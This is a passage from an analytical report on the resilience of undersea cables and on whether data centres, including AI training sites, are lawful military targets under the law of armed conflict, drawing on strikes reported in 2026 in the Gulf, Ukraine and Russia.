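The ICPC puts deliberate damage, including theft and vandalism, at under one per cent of faults, which would be fewer than two a year. The true figure may be higher, because the ICPC does not investigate causes and says the intent behind some incidents cannot be verified. Even if it were five times as high, accidents would still account for nearly all the damage.

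### Raising the cost of an attack

Frazier argues that deterrence depends on three variables: an attack's cost to the attacker, its likelihood of success, and the damage it does if it succeeds. Most measures that make sabotage less likely to succeed also prevent accidents or reduce their effects. This overlap is useful because nearly all the evidence about what works comes from accidents. There have been too few confirmed attacks to show that any measure has deterred one.

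Frazier calculates an attacker's expected cost as the expense of finding and breaking the cable, plus the punishment multiplied by the chance of being caught. If that chance is one in ten, the maximum American fine for deliberate damage, $5,000, adds $500 to the expected cost. New Zealand's maximum of NZ$250,000, about $150,000, adds $15,000, and Uruguay's, about $450,000, adds $45,000. All of these are small compared with the average cost of repairing a telecoms cable, which the ICPC puts at £500,000 to £1 million. Prison is a serious penalty for the crew, as the Finnish sentences in the Fitburg case show, but it doesn't punish whoever may have sent them.

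CSIS reports that the U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2025 to keep foreign adversaries from acquiring equipment for undersea cable projects. Two months later, senators introduced a bill that would increase punishments for cable damage and require the president to sanction foreigners who cause it intentionally. Unlike a fine, sanctions could affect a shipowner who never enters an American port.

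Better detection may do more than higher fines. Cheap commercial satellites and software that flags odd behaviour, such as a ship loitering over a cable with its tracking signal off, let even small states and private companies watch large areas of sea. Joel Coito of CSIS hopes that insurers would then drop suspect ships or charge them more. That could work on commercial owners but would work less well on governments, which can use ships without proper insurance. Tracking signals can also be faked. Frazier expects underwater drones to make attacks cheaper, and cites evidence that Iran has developed some for use against fixed targets.

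### Making an attack less likely to succeed

Most damage happens in waters shallower than 300 metres, where companies can bury and armour a cable. Singapore requires them to bury cables within its port limits deep enough to survive an anchor dropped by a very large oil tanker, which can mean 4 to 12 metres. The ICPC recommends keeping cables at least 300 metres apart in shallow water, so that one anchor is less likely to catch several.

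Operators can also use the cable itself to detect threats. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument on shore sends laser pulses down a fibre and measures the light that scatters back. Vibrations on the seabed strain the glass slightly and change that light, so the operator can tell where along the cable something is moving. ITU reports that each instrument can cover about 150 km of cable and track trawling gear up to 3 km away. The operator can then use ship-tracking data to identify the ship and radio its captain. This should stop a careless crew, but probably not one that means to damage the cable, unless a patrol boat is nearby.

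Australia and New Zealand have gone furthest with protection zones. New Zealand has ten, and Australia's extend up to 200 nautical miles offshore. The rules cover bottom trawling as well as anchoring and can be detailed. In the southern Sydney zone, ships may anchor within 500 metres of the low-water mark, and further out only under conditions such as a limit on anchor weight. They may not anchor where the water is over 100 metres deep.

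Zones make enforcement easier because a prosecutor only has to prove that a ship anchored where anchoring is banned. Uruguay, which bans anchoring within a nautical mile of charted cables in its EEZ, can punish a ship even if its anchor misses the cable. But ITU warns that beyond 12 nautical miles a state can enforce such rules only against ships that fly its own flag. Zones also encourage companies to lay cables close together, which makes a single accident or attack more damaging.

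The evidence that protection zones reduce faults is weak. Australia needs few cable repairs, but the ITU attributes this to fewer cables, long distances between landmasses and a fairly short continental shelf, all of which would be true without the zones.

Patrols are equally hard to judge. In January 2025, about three weeks after the Eagle S incident, NATO began Baltic Sentry, a mission that uses warships, patrol aircraft and naval drones to watch over undersea infrastructure. The Baltic normally has only a few faults a year, so a year with few faults would be weak evidence that the patrols work. They did not stop the Fitburg from causing damage in December 2025, but the Finnish authorities got its crew to raise the anchor, which may have protected the next cable on its route. The ICPC accepts that patrols can contribute but wants them as part of a broader strategy that includes better routes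 and faster repairs.

### Limiting the damage

When two Baltic cables broke in November 2024, operators rerouted the traffic, users noticed almost nothing, and repair ships fixed both within two weeks. But when several cables off Côte d'Ivoire failed in March 2024, internet users across much of Africa had slow service or none. ITU cites an estimate that one of the 12 countries affected lost $590 million in four days.

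Rerouting buys time for the repair, which goes roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | Engineers on shore send test signals down the cable and time the echo; an echo after a thousandth of a second puts the break about 100 km away | 1–3 days |
| Mobilise | The maintenance company assigns a ship, loads spare cable and applies for permits | 3–5 days, or longer if permits are slow |
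| Sail | The ship travels to the fault | 2–5 days, but over 10 in remote areas |
| Recover | The crew raises the cable with a grapnel or an underwater robot and cuts out the damaged part | Hours in shallow water, several days in difficult conditions |
| Splice | Specialists join in a new length while the ship holds its position for 24 hours or more per joint | 1–3 days, in calm weather |
| Rebury and test | A robot buries the cable again and engineers check the signal | 1–3 days |

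These steps take one to three weeks in total, but the wait for a ship to start work can be much longer. ITU reports that the average wait grew from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024. A few very slow cases raise the average, and half of all repairs from 2007 to 2024 began within eight days. Frazier cites industry figures in which the average repair time fell from 78 days in 2022 to 32 in 2025, so the trend may not be as steady as ITU's figures suggest.

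ITU's report attributes repair delays to permits in one chapter and to a shortage of ships in another. The argument for permits is that the numbers of repairs and repair ships have both been stable. ICPC (2026) compares repair times across countries to encourage governments to speed up permits, so the industry has an interest in attributing delays to them. Britain lets repair ships obtain authorisation in advance, and work there begins after about eight days on average, but its nearby cable depots may also shorten the wait.

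Each explanation is probably right in some places. In the Red Sea in 2024, one operator expected to wait up to eight weeks for approval. Africa has a single dedicated repair ship, stationed in Cape Town, more than ten days' sailing from a fault in the north of the continent. Only 20 to 25 ships worldwide are used mainly for repairs, and a new one costs $100 million to $150 million.

### Shared ships and soft commitments

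Cable owners have dealt with the shortage partly by forming maintenance zones, in which they jointly pay for standby ships and depots of spare cable. The Yokohama zone, which dates from 1997, keeps ships and spares in China, Japan and South Korea. According to one of the zone's own operators, these ships usually reach a fault in the core area within 24 to 48 hours, while ships not already in position take five to seven days. The arrangement has lasted even though the three countries often quarrel, and each has cables that the others' ships may have to repair.

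Agreements between governments have been much looser. The New York Joint Statement of September 2024, which the United States, the EU and more than a dozen other governments endorsed, sets out principles on secure suppliers, diverse routes and quick repair. It is not binding, and neither China nor Russia joined it.

The International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience, which ITU and the ICPC set up in the same year, had a wider membership. Officials from China's industry ministry and Britain's technology department jointly led its work on repair. Its recommendations include a single government contact for each country's repair permits, a voluntary system for sharing anonymous data on faults, and port inspections to check that ships have secured their anchors. Such inspections are a sensible way to deal with ships whose flag states take little interest, and they might have caught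 the Eagle S's worn brake. But both the Eagle S and the Fitburg sailed from Russian ports, so Russian inspectors would have had to do the checking.

ITU's *The Porto Declaration on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026) describes the International Advisory Body's recommendations as non-binding. The body finished its programme in July 2026, according to ITU's *International Advisory Body approves landmark report to strengthen submarine cable resilience* (2026), so governments now have to decide whether to follow its advice. Its final report acknowledges that the recommendations largely avoid the subject of deliberate damage. That omission probably made it easier for rivals to take part.

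The EU's 2025 action plan covers prevention, detection, repair and deterrence. EU rules already require operators of digital infrastructure to report significant incidents. Under the plan, experts have mapped Europe's cables, written guidance for stress tests and, in February 2026, published a set of protective measures. The EU has committed over €600 million to network links, mostly undersea cables. It plans to spend another €347 million in 2026 and 2027, which is roughly the price of one long ocean cable. It is too early to say whether any of this has reduced faults or shortened repairs.

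The case for relying on redundancy and soft commitments is that they work no matter who broke the cable. Traffic can move to another route before anyone identifies a ship, proves intent or persuades a flag state to act. Governments can also agree to faster permits without giving up any right they value.

### Places with one or two cables

Countries without redundant cables suffer most from a break. When Tonga lost its only international cable in 2022, remittances, worth about 40 per cent of the country's GDP, more or less stopped.

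A second cable would help a great deal against ordinary accidents. If each cable is out of service for two weeks a year, at random, a country with one cable is cut off for two weeks a year, a country with two for about 13 hours on average, and a country with three for about half an hour. The second cable therefore prevents far more outage time than the tenth, but it is the hardest to finance. ITU estimates that a separate route costs 15 to 25 per cent more than following an existing one, and lenders usually want buyers for 40 to 60 per cent of the capacity in advance. Small islands rarely have that many customers, so they depend on development banks or on a branch from a larger cable nearby.

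Several cables can also fail at once. In both 2020 and 2023, rock falls in the Congo Canyon, off central Africa, broke two cables at the same time. Early in 2023, a south-east Asian country had faults on all five of its cables and lost three-quarters of its capacity, and the repairs took until November. At least 17 cables pass through the narrow strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. An attacker can choose cables that back each other up and cut them on the same day, so redundancy gives less protection against sabotage than the accident record suggests.

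Soft commitments help these places even less. Quicker permits in Tonga would not have brought a repair ship any closer, and ITU notes that a single vessel serves the South Pacific from Australia to Hawaii. When several cables fail at once, ships often go to the busiest routes first, so the countries with the fewest alternatives may wait longest. A saboteur who wanted to isolate a country would therefore do best to target one of them. Satellites are a better backup in these countries than in a large economy because they may be able to carry a small population's essential traffic, but someone has to arrange and pay for the capacity before the cable breaks.

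## Are data centres lawful targets in war?

Armed forces attacked data centres in two wars in 2026. The law of armed conflict has no special rule for data centres, just as it has almost none for cables, so lawyers apply the general test for military objectives. A data centre can meet that test if it runs an army's software, but not if it serves only shops and banks. The two kinds may look identical from the air, and a single building may serve both military and civilian users.

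### The Gulf strikes

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March Iran struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed 136 drones. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from later that month, the strikes caused severe fires and power cuts, and the buildings were damaged further during the firefighting. Another drone damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, apparently by hitting something nearby. It is unclear whether that drone was aimed at the data centre.

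People in the Emirates lost access to apps including those for banking and food delivery. AWS designs its regions so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails, but this attack damaged two sites in one country on the same day. Amazon urged customers to back up their data in other regions. Its data centres in the Emirates had not fully recovered by 11 March.

More attacks followed. Georgia Tech lists an 11 March missile strike, apparently American or Israeli, on a Tehran data centre belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah. On 31 March Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets. A drone hit an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day, and on 2 April Iranian state media claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

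Just Security reports that, according to Iranian state television, the Revolutionary Guards launched the March attacks to find out what the data centres were doing for the enemy's armed forces and spies. Setting fire to a building seems unlikely to reveal that.

No public evidence shows whether any military was using the three AWS sites. Amazon is one of four companies that supply cloud services to the Pentagon under a shared contract. US forces also reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude models during the war, and Just Security presumes that these ran in Amazon data centres, though not necessarily in the Gulf. But the Pentagon normally requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. Just Security therefore thinks any military use of the Gulf sites was more likely to involve running AI models than storing data, because armies want computing close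 to the fighting to avoid delays. That reasoning fits systems that must react within a fraction of a second better than it fits language models, which take seconds to write an answer, while a signal crosses a continent in a few hundredths of a second.

### Russian and Ukrainian attacks

Russian forces stepped up their strikes on Ukrainian data centres and telecoms sites from mid-September 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin wanted to weaken Ukraine's economy after battlefield setbacks (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure*, 2026).

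Most of the reported targets were in Kyiv. Overnight into 24 September, strikes damaged equipment at the hosting companies CityHost and MiroHost, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reports that a strike on 25 September damaged a data centre that the telecoms company Datagroup ran in an office building, but its services continued from backup sites. It also reports that a strike on 26 September forced a Cosmonova data centre to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports at least three deaths and seven injuries from the attack on 25 September.

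Russia's Defence Ministry then announced further strikes on data centres almost daily. It named sites belonging to Omega Telecom and Kyivstar on 27 September, the Bi-mobile and Parkovyi sites on 29 September, and the De Novo site on 30 September. Ukrainian officials said the September strikes had disrupted service for about 100,000 households. On 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data centre, which the company said it could not restore, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

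Ukraine's main target was Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Its drones hit Yandex data centres in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and the Vladimir region on 11 October. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Sasovo and Vladimir went completely offline and that Kaluga lost part of its equipment. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70 per cent of normal after the Sasovo strike alone. Meduza expected full recovery to take months (*Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*).

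Yandex used the Sasovo site to train AI. In 2021, the company said the site housed two of the three supercomputers it used to train its language model, YandexGPT, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Yandex declined to say whether the drones had damaged the supercomputers.

The strikes disrupted civilian services well beyond Yandex's own apps. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, lists disruption to taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors used by people with diabetes. Public bodies and companies in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova also appear to use Yandex's email and domain services, so the strikes could affect countries that are not fighting.

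### What each side said

On 26 September, Russia's Defence Ministry said that the data centres "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that the Omega Telecom and Kyivstar sites supplied troops with high-speed internet. *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, repeats the ministry's description of De Novo as a main exchange point for internet traffic serving the Ukrainian forces.

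Ukraine instead described the Sasovo strike as a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. President Zelensky told journalists afterwards, "We always respond in kind," but did not claim that the Russian army was using Sasovo (Hyatt, 2026).

*Data Centers as Military Objectives*, by the international lawyers Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), examines both Ukraine's and Russia's justifications. Коледа (2026), in *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России*, an article on the pro-Kremlin site ANNA News, cites it for the view that Ukraine's strikes may be unlawful because Ukraine has not shown that the sites had a military use. This citation is selective, since the same objection would apply to any Russian claim made without evidence. However, although an attacker needs enough information before it attacks, it may keep that information secret.

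### The test for a military objective

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but nearly the same rules bind them as customary law. Iran's attack on the Emirates started an armed conflict between the two countries, so these rules applied even to the first strike. Other rules determine whether Iran had any right to attack.

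Article 52 prohibits attacks on civilian objects, which it defines as all objects that are not military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

For a commercial data centre, "use" and "purpose" nearly always decide the first part of the test. Use means what the building is doing now, and purpose means what its operators or the army intend to do with it later. The particular building has to be doing something for the military, or be about to, so the owner's contracts do not settle either point. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon, for example, does not make every Amazon building a target.

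The contribution does not have to be large. Storing intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI would be enough, but storing the personnel files of civilian park rangers would not. Lawyers disagree about how close the link to the fighting must be. Under the US Defense Department's manual, the contribution need not be direct or proximate, whereas a study group of the International Law Association required a proximate connection between the object and the fighting. A company that supplies soldiers with the same internet service as everyone else is a borderline case. If Russia's claim about intelligence data is true, the link would be close enough under either standard.

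The second part of the test is usually harder to pass. The advantage must be military, and it must be concrete rather than speculative. If the Institute for the Study of War was right that Russia mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's economy, that aim could not make a data centre a lawful target. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, about strikes connected with a Russian online retailer, draws on earlier work by Schmitt for the rule that commanders must judge each facility separately. Proof that one Yandex building serves the army would be weak evidence about the next. Iran's list of American companies ignores this rule. So does the warning by its Tasnim news agency, quoted by the digital rights group SMEX, that firms which had supplied technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets.

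Backups complicate the second part of the test, whether an attack offers a definite military advantage. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* argues that attackers should assess the advantage without regard to whether other sites can take over. Just Security agrees that destroying one of several copies of military data still offers a definite advantage, but counts it as a small one. Under either approach, an army can't make a data centre immune by keeping a copy elsewhere. Just Security's approach is more useful to civilians, because a small advantage justifies less civilian harm.

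### Doubt and retaliation

An attacker is often unsure what is inside a data centre. Under the prevailing view, it must then presume that the building is civilian, and the American manual contains a similar presumption. The attacker does not need complete certainty. The amount of doubt allowed depends on the value of the target, the likelihood that the attack will achieve its aim and the civilian harm if the attacker is wrong. But an attack based on too little information is unlawful even if the building turns out to have been full of military servers.

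If the Revolutionary Guards attacked to find out what role the sites played, as Iran's explanation suggests, they attacked before making the checks that should have come first. According to Just Security, Iran more likely suspected military use and acted on the suspicion, in which case the question is how strong the suspicion was. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. Just Security did not reach a conclusion, because outsiders don't know whether a military used the sites or what Iran knew about it. That caution is reasonable, but Iran's own explanation weakens its case.

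Ukraine's explanation raises the question of reprisals. People often call any act of revenge a reprisal, but in law the term means an act that would normally break the law of armed conflict, done to make the enemy stop breaking it. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* explains that a retaliatory strike on a valid military objective that follows the other rules is a lawful attack whatever its motive, not a reprisal.

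Article 52, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, also bans reprisals against civilian objects, so a claim to be retaliating "in kind" has no legal effect. Sasovo was a lawful target only if it was a military objective, regardless of Russia's own attacks.

There may be other grounds that Zelensky did not mention. He said he could not share all the details, so Ukraine may have secret evidence about Yandex's work for the Russian state. The data centre is also on the site of the Sasta machine-tool plant. A factory that makes tools for weapons production could be a military objective, in which case Ukraine would have to weigh the damage to the data centre as collateral harm. But Ukraine presented the strike as a response to attacks on data centres, which suggests that the factory was not the intended target.

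### Three AI sites

The test gives different answers for AI data centres that look the same from outside.

If an army rents chips in a commercial data centre to run a model that sorts drone footage and suggests targets, the data centre is a military objective, because its current use contributes to military action and disabling it would slow the army down. It stops being one if the army moves this work elsewhere and has no plans to return. Such a move can be quick, since the army can run the model at other sites. An attacker who relies on last month's intelligence may therefore destroy a building that has since become civilian, so it should check again shortly before the strike if it can.

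According to Just Security, a data centre is not a lawful target merely because it once trained a model the army now uses, if it has since gone back to other work. The army has its own copy of the model, so destroying the site would bring no definite military advantage. That changes if the developer is retraining the model for the army with new data from the front, or has firm plans to do so.

A harder case is a data centre training a general-purpose model that the developer intends to sell to everyone and that the army might buy. Just Security counts future use only when it is almost certain. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol also rules out attacks that offer only potential or indeterminate advantages. A government that fears what a rival's model might do would have trouble meeting those standards. It would have a much stronger case if the rival's defence ministry had already ordered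 the finished model. Developers rarely announce such orders, and governments often keep them secret, so the attacker's evidence would probably come from its spies.

**A site with only civilian users** is a civilian object, and attacking it is unlawful even if the same company hosts military work in a different building. The attack is still unlawful even if the site is worth billions and its loss would badly hurt the enemy's economy. On the public evidence, Sasovo fits this case or the previous one. It was used to train a commercial language model, and no published report shows that the Russian army used the model or the site. The Intercept (2026) asked whether the servers of companies that collaborate with militaries are "fair game". Collaboration does not make all of a company's servers lawful targets, but some of its buildings may be.

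### One building, two ways of counting the harm

Most commercial data centres serve many customers in the same building. Lawyers call a building shared by military and civilian users a dual-use object, but the law has no such category. If part of a connected building serves the military and meets the test for a military objective, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes one. The attacker must then respect the proportionality rule, as it must with cables, and take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm.

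States and experts disagree about what counts as civilian harm inside the building. The United States and Israel hold that once the whole building is a military objective, none of its contents count separately, at least when the attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. The ICRC is the best-known supporter of the opposite view, also widely accepted, that the attacker must count damage to the parts that serve civilians.

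Take a building with 1,000 racks of servers. An army rents 100 racks to run its targeting model. A hospital, a bank and some online shops use the other 900. Ten technicians work there at night, and there is a pharmacy next door. If a missile would burn down the building, the two views treat the harm like this:

| Expected harm | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or injuries among the technicians | Counts | Counts |
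| Damage to the pharmacy | Counts | Counts |
| Patients who come to physical harm because the hospital's systems fail | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Destruction of the 900 civilian racks | Does not count | Counts if the attacker can tell that they serve only civilians |
| Loss of civilian customers' data | Does not count | Disputed |
| Shops that cannot take orders for a week | Does not count | Unlikely to count unless it leads to physical harm |

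The two views differ most when few people are at risk. Suppose the army's model also runs at two other sites, so destroying this one brings little advantage. Suppose too that the technicians leave after the attacker warns them, and that the hospital has a backup. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker then has only the pharmacy to weigh. On the ICRC view, it would also have to justify burning 900 racks of other people's equipment for a small gain, and might be unable to.

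The ICRC view would also require the attacker to look for a narrower method. If the army's racks were in their own hall and a small weapon could destroy that hall alone, the attacker would have to use it. A cyber operation that cut off the army's access might spare everyone else. Under the American and Israeli view, the attacker must still consider alternatives, but only to protect the technicians, the pharmacy and others outside the military objective.

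Both views have a practical argument behind them. An attacker usually cannot learn who rents which rack, since operators keep that secret, and a rule that counted every civilian server could reward an army for placing its servers among those of hospitals. But an army that rents a tenth of a building should not be able to remove all protection from the equipment of the other customers, who may not know it is there. The ICRC's view seems fairer to those customers, but it may help them less than it appears to, because cloud software constantly moves customers' work between machines. In a building run that way, few racks may serve only civilians, and an attacker could honestly say that it could not identify them.

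Both views leave a bigger gap in protection. Most of the harm from losing a data centre is loss of service, as it is with a cable, and lawyers have not settled whether an attacker must ever weigh such losses by themselves. They agree that inconvenience does not count. Just Security gives the example of a Dubai resident who cannot access a bank account, which the attacker could ignore unless it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The glucose monitors that stopped working after the Yandex strikes are a harder case. If a patient fell seriously ill as a result, that would be an injury, but the attacker had to weigh it only if it was foreseeable. Such harm is more foreseeable now, because the next attacker on a large cloud provider can hardly claim not to know that medical devices depend on such providers.

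### Is data an "object"?

The rules protect civilian objects, and the drafters of the 1977 rules were thinking of things like houses and bridges. Most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts concluded that data is not an object because it is intangible. Other lawyers argue for a broader meaning that includes data. Deleting a country's land registry or tax records could hurt civilians far more than destroying a warehouse, and it would be odd if the law protected only the warehouse. *Scenario 12*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, examines the question for several kinds of data, including military files, essential civilian records and propaganda.

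The dispute over whether data is an object matters more for cyber operations than for missile strikes. A missile that destroys a data centre destroys servers, which are objects on any view. A hacker may wipe the same records and leave the machines working. If data is not an object and nothing else is damaged, such an operation might not count as an attack on a civilian object. The duty of precaution may favour a cyber operation against a shared building as the less destructive option, but an attacker who chooses it may also escape the rules that would have limited what it deleted.

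Counting data as an object would not protect all of it. Military data could become a military objective in its own right, and an attacker could then lawfully target it for deletion. The attacker would have to weigh any loss of civilian data on the same servers as collateral damage.

The most valuable thing in an AI data centre may be a trained model, a file of numbers that fits on ordinary storage but may have taken thousands of chips months to produce. If a strike destroyed the only copy of a civilian medical model, an attacker who did not regard data as an object would count the lost disks as damage but not the lost model. Developers normally keep copies elsewhere, so finished models should rarely be lost this way. The risk is greater during training, when the latest saved version may exist only at the site.

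### What the defender must do

Each party to a conflict must also take feasible steps, known as passive precautions, to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of enemy attacks. *Taking Care Against the Computer* (McKenzie and Massingham, 2021) applies this duty to digital infrastructure. At its simplest, the duty is to keep military installations away from civilians, which for a data centre means keeping military computing away from civilian computing.

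Just Security describes three ways to separate military from civilian computing. The safest is for the armed forces not to use data centres that also serve civilians. South Korea built a separate Defense Integrated Data Center, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. If the armed forces need a commercial provider, they can ask for separate facilities. Amazon sells self-contained modular data centres, which the Pentagon can set up wherever it needs them. If separate facilities are impossible, the armed forces can at least avoid sharing buildings with the most important civilian services, such as health and banking.

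These duties apply only as far as is feasible, taking military needs into account. Israel argues that the big technology companies offer advanced chips and storage that a state could not provide for itself. This argument is serious for AI, because a few companies own the most capable hardware and a government may wait years for its own. But feasibility also depends on when a government starts. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime decisions about where data centres are located and how well their operators protect them may determine the risk to civilians in war. A large AI campus takes one to two years to build, so a government that waits for a crisis will have to use the data centres it already shares with civilians.

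Even if the defender neglects its duties, the attacker must still meet its own. If an army puts its targeting model in a hospital's data centre, for example, the attacker must still weigh the harm to patients. Sharing a building does not prove that the army acted in bad faith, since it may simply have bought the same cloud service as civilian customers.

### Does sharing create the danger?

ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that armed forces endanger civilian infrastructure when they put their data, models and AI systems in shared commercial clouds. Sharing makes it more plausible that a civilian site is a target, and makes the harm from an attack harder to contain. SMEX goes further, arguing that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, and that governments, operators and their customers must take precautions to keep data centres from becoming targets. Exempting data centres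 would require a change in the law, because under the present test a data centre that runs military AI can clearly be a target.

The argument about sharing is legally correct. Without military customers, a data centre could not meet the test for a military objective, and an attacker could not honestly justify hitting it. Even a few military racks can change that, and the public does not know which buildings have them. Amazon's other customers in the Gulf still cannot check whether they share a building with an army.

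This argument explains the 2026 attacks less well. There is no public evidence that armies were using the Gulf sites or Sasovo. Iran threatened whole companies, and Ukraine retaliated in kind. Strictly separating military from civilian computing might not have stopped either of them, though it would have made their strikes harder to justify. Separation also exposes the army, since a building that holds only military computers is easy to identify as a target. Governments may hesitate to give up the cover they get from sharing a cloud with civilians, even though the duty to protect civilians is meant to stop them relying on it.

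Moving data out of reach may work better than separating it. DIESL reports that Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while digital sovereignty policies and Western sanctions have concentrated Russia's critical systems in domestic data centres. It concludes that Russia is more exposed. A Russian strike on Ukrainian data held in another country would be an attack on that country, which Russia has strong reasons to avoid. This protection works only if the enemy is unwilling to attack the host. The Emirates and Bahrain were not at war with Iran on 27 February, but within days data centres in both countries were burning or damaged.

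## Which gaps in cable law reappear for data centres?

Some weaknesses of cable law, such as the difficulty of telling sabotage from an accident, would be just as serious for a data centre on land, while others, such as the limits on arresting a foreign crew, arise only at sea.

### Arresting and trying the attacker

On land, the host state can arrest and try an attacker. No rule like Article 97 of UNCLOS reserves the case for another country, even if a foreign company owns the building. The host state can also set security rules for the site before an attack. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, treats it as an open question whether governments should require physical protection at foreign-owned data centres, and what the owners would owe in return.

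A milder version of the jurisdiction gap remains when one country relies on a data centre in another. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of essential government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. If someone attacked that site, Estonia would lose those copies, but only Luxembourg's police could make an arrest there. Estonia is still much better off than a country that depends on a distant flag state, because the attack would be a crime on Luxembourg's soil and its government would want to solve it.

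### Data centres on the seabed, on ships and in orbit

A few data centres have been placed on the seabed. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 as an experiment, and the Chinese company Highlander has since installed a commercial one off Hainan. Both sites are close to shore, where the coastal state's ordinary law applies.

A seabed data centre further out, in the EEZ, would still have protections that most cables there lack, because UNCLOS gives the coastal state exclusive jurisdiction over economic installations but not over most cables. The International Law Association's *Third Report on Intentional Damage to Submarine Cables and Pipelines* (2024) concludes that the coastal state can criminalise attacks on such installations, and can pursue and arrest ships that break the rules of the 500-metre safety zones around them. A 1988 protocol on fixed platforms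 also requires its parties to establish jurisdiction over attacks on structures attached to their continental shelf for "economic purposes", which could well include a data centre. The association's committee thought it reasonable to extend that protocol to cables that a platform needs to work, but not to ordinary international cables.

Data centres could also be put on ships. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines announced plans to convert a vessel into a floating data centre. Such a ship would be subject to the port state's law in port, and mainly to its flag state's law beyond the territorial sea. Existing treaties would protect the ship fairly well even beyond the territorial sea. An attack on it from another ship for private ends would be piracy, and the 1988 convention on maritime safety covers planting a bomb on a ship. Neither the piracy rules nor the 1988 convention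 clearly covers cutting the cable that linked the ship to its users.

No full-scale commercial data centre operates in space, according to D Young & Co's *Data in space* (2026), but companies are seeking permission to build them. The appeal is cheap solar power. Mondaq's *Off-World Compute, Earthly Laws* quotes the start-up Starcloud's projection that energy will cost a tenth as much in orbit as on land. The International Bar Association's *In orbit* explains that, under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* compares this state to a ship's flag state and proposes extending its authority to the data on board.

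However, registration does not settle which of the registering state's laws apply. Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) reports that the US communications regulator, which licenses satellites, proposed in 2025 to exempt space operations from environmental review because their effects occur outside American jurisdiction.

Space law is stronger than the law of the sea on state responsibility for private activities. States must authorise and supervise private space activities and are internationally responsible for them, as Mondaq notes. If a company's satellite disabled an orbital data centre, the victim could hold the company's government responsible without proving that it had ordered the act, whereas a country that loses a cable to a merchant ship usually has to prove that a government ordered the damage. But collecting evidence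 would be harder in orbit than at sea, because no police force or navy could board the satellite.

### Suspects who have left the country

Someone who attacks a data centre and gets home may be as safe from prosecution as a ship's crew that damages a cable and reaches a port that ignores them. Cable law offers little help, since Article 113 of UNCLOS requires states only to pass laws and doesn't say they must enforce them, whereas treaties on terrorism go further.

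The most relevant treaty is the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings* (1997). It covers anyone who unlawfully and intentionally places or detonates an explosive or other lethal device in or against certain places. These include any "infrastructure facility", defined as a public or private facility that provides services to the public, "such as water, sewage, energy, fuel or communications". The bomber must intend either to kill or seriously injure people, or to cause extensive destruction likely to result in major economic loss.

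A data centre that runs banking or messaging apps should fit this definition, since the list of services is only illustrative. A site that answers the public's chatbot requests probably fits too. A site that only trains models is a less clear case, because it serves nobody until the developer releases the model. A substation on the public grid is plainly covered, but one that supplies a single private campus might not be.

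Suppose a citizen of state A bombs a data centre in state B and flees to state C, and all three are parties. Both A and B must be able to try the suspect, A because the suspect is its citizen and B because the bombing happened there. State C must either extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". It cannot refuse extradition merely because the motive was political. It may refuse if it has substantial grounds to think that the aim is to punish the suspect for their religion, nationality or political opinion, but it must then submit the case to its own prosecutors. The parties must also help one another obtain evidence.

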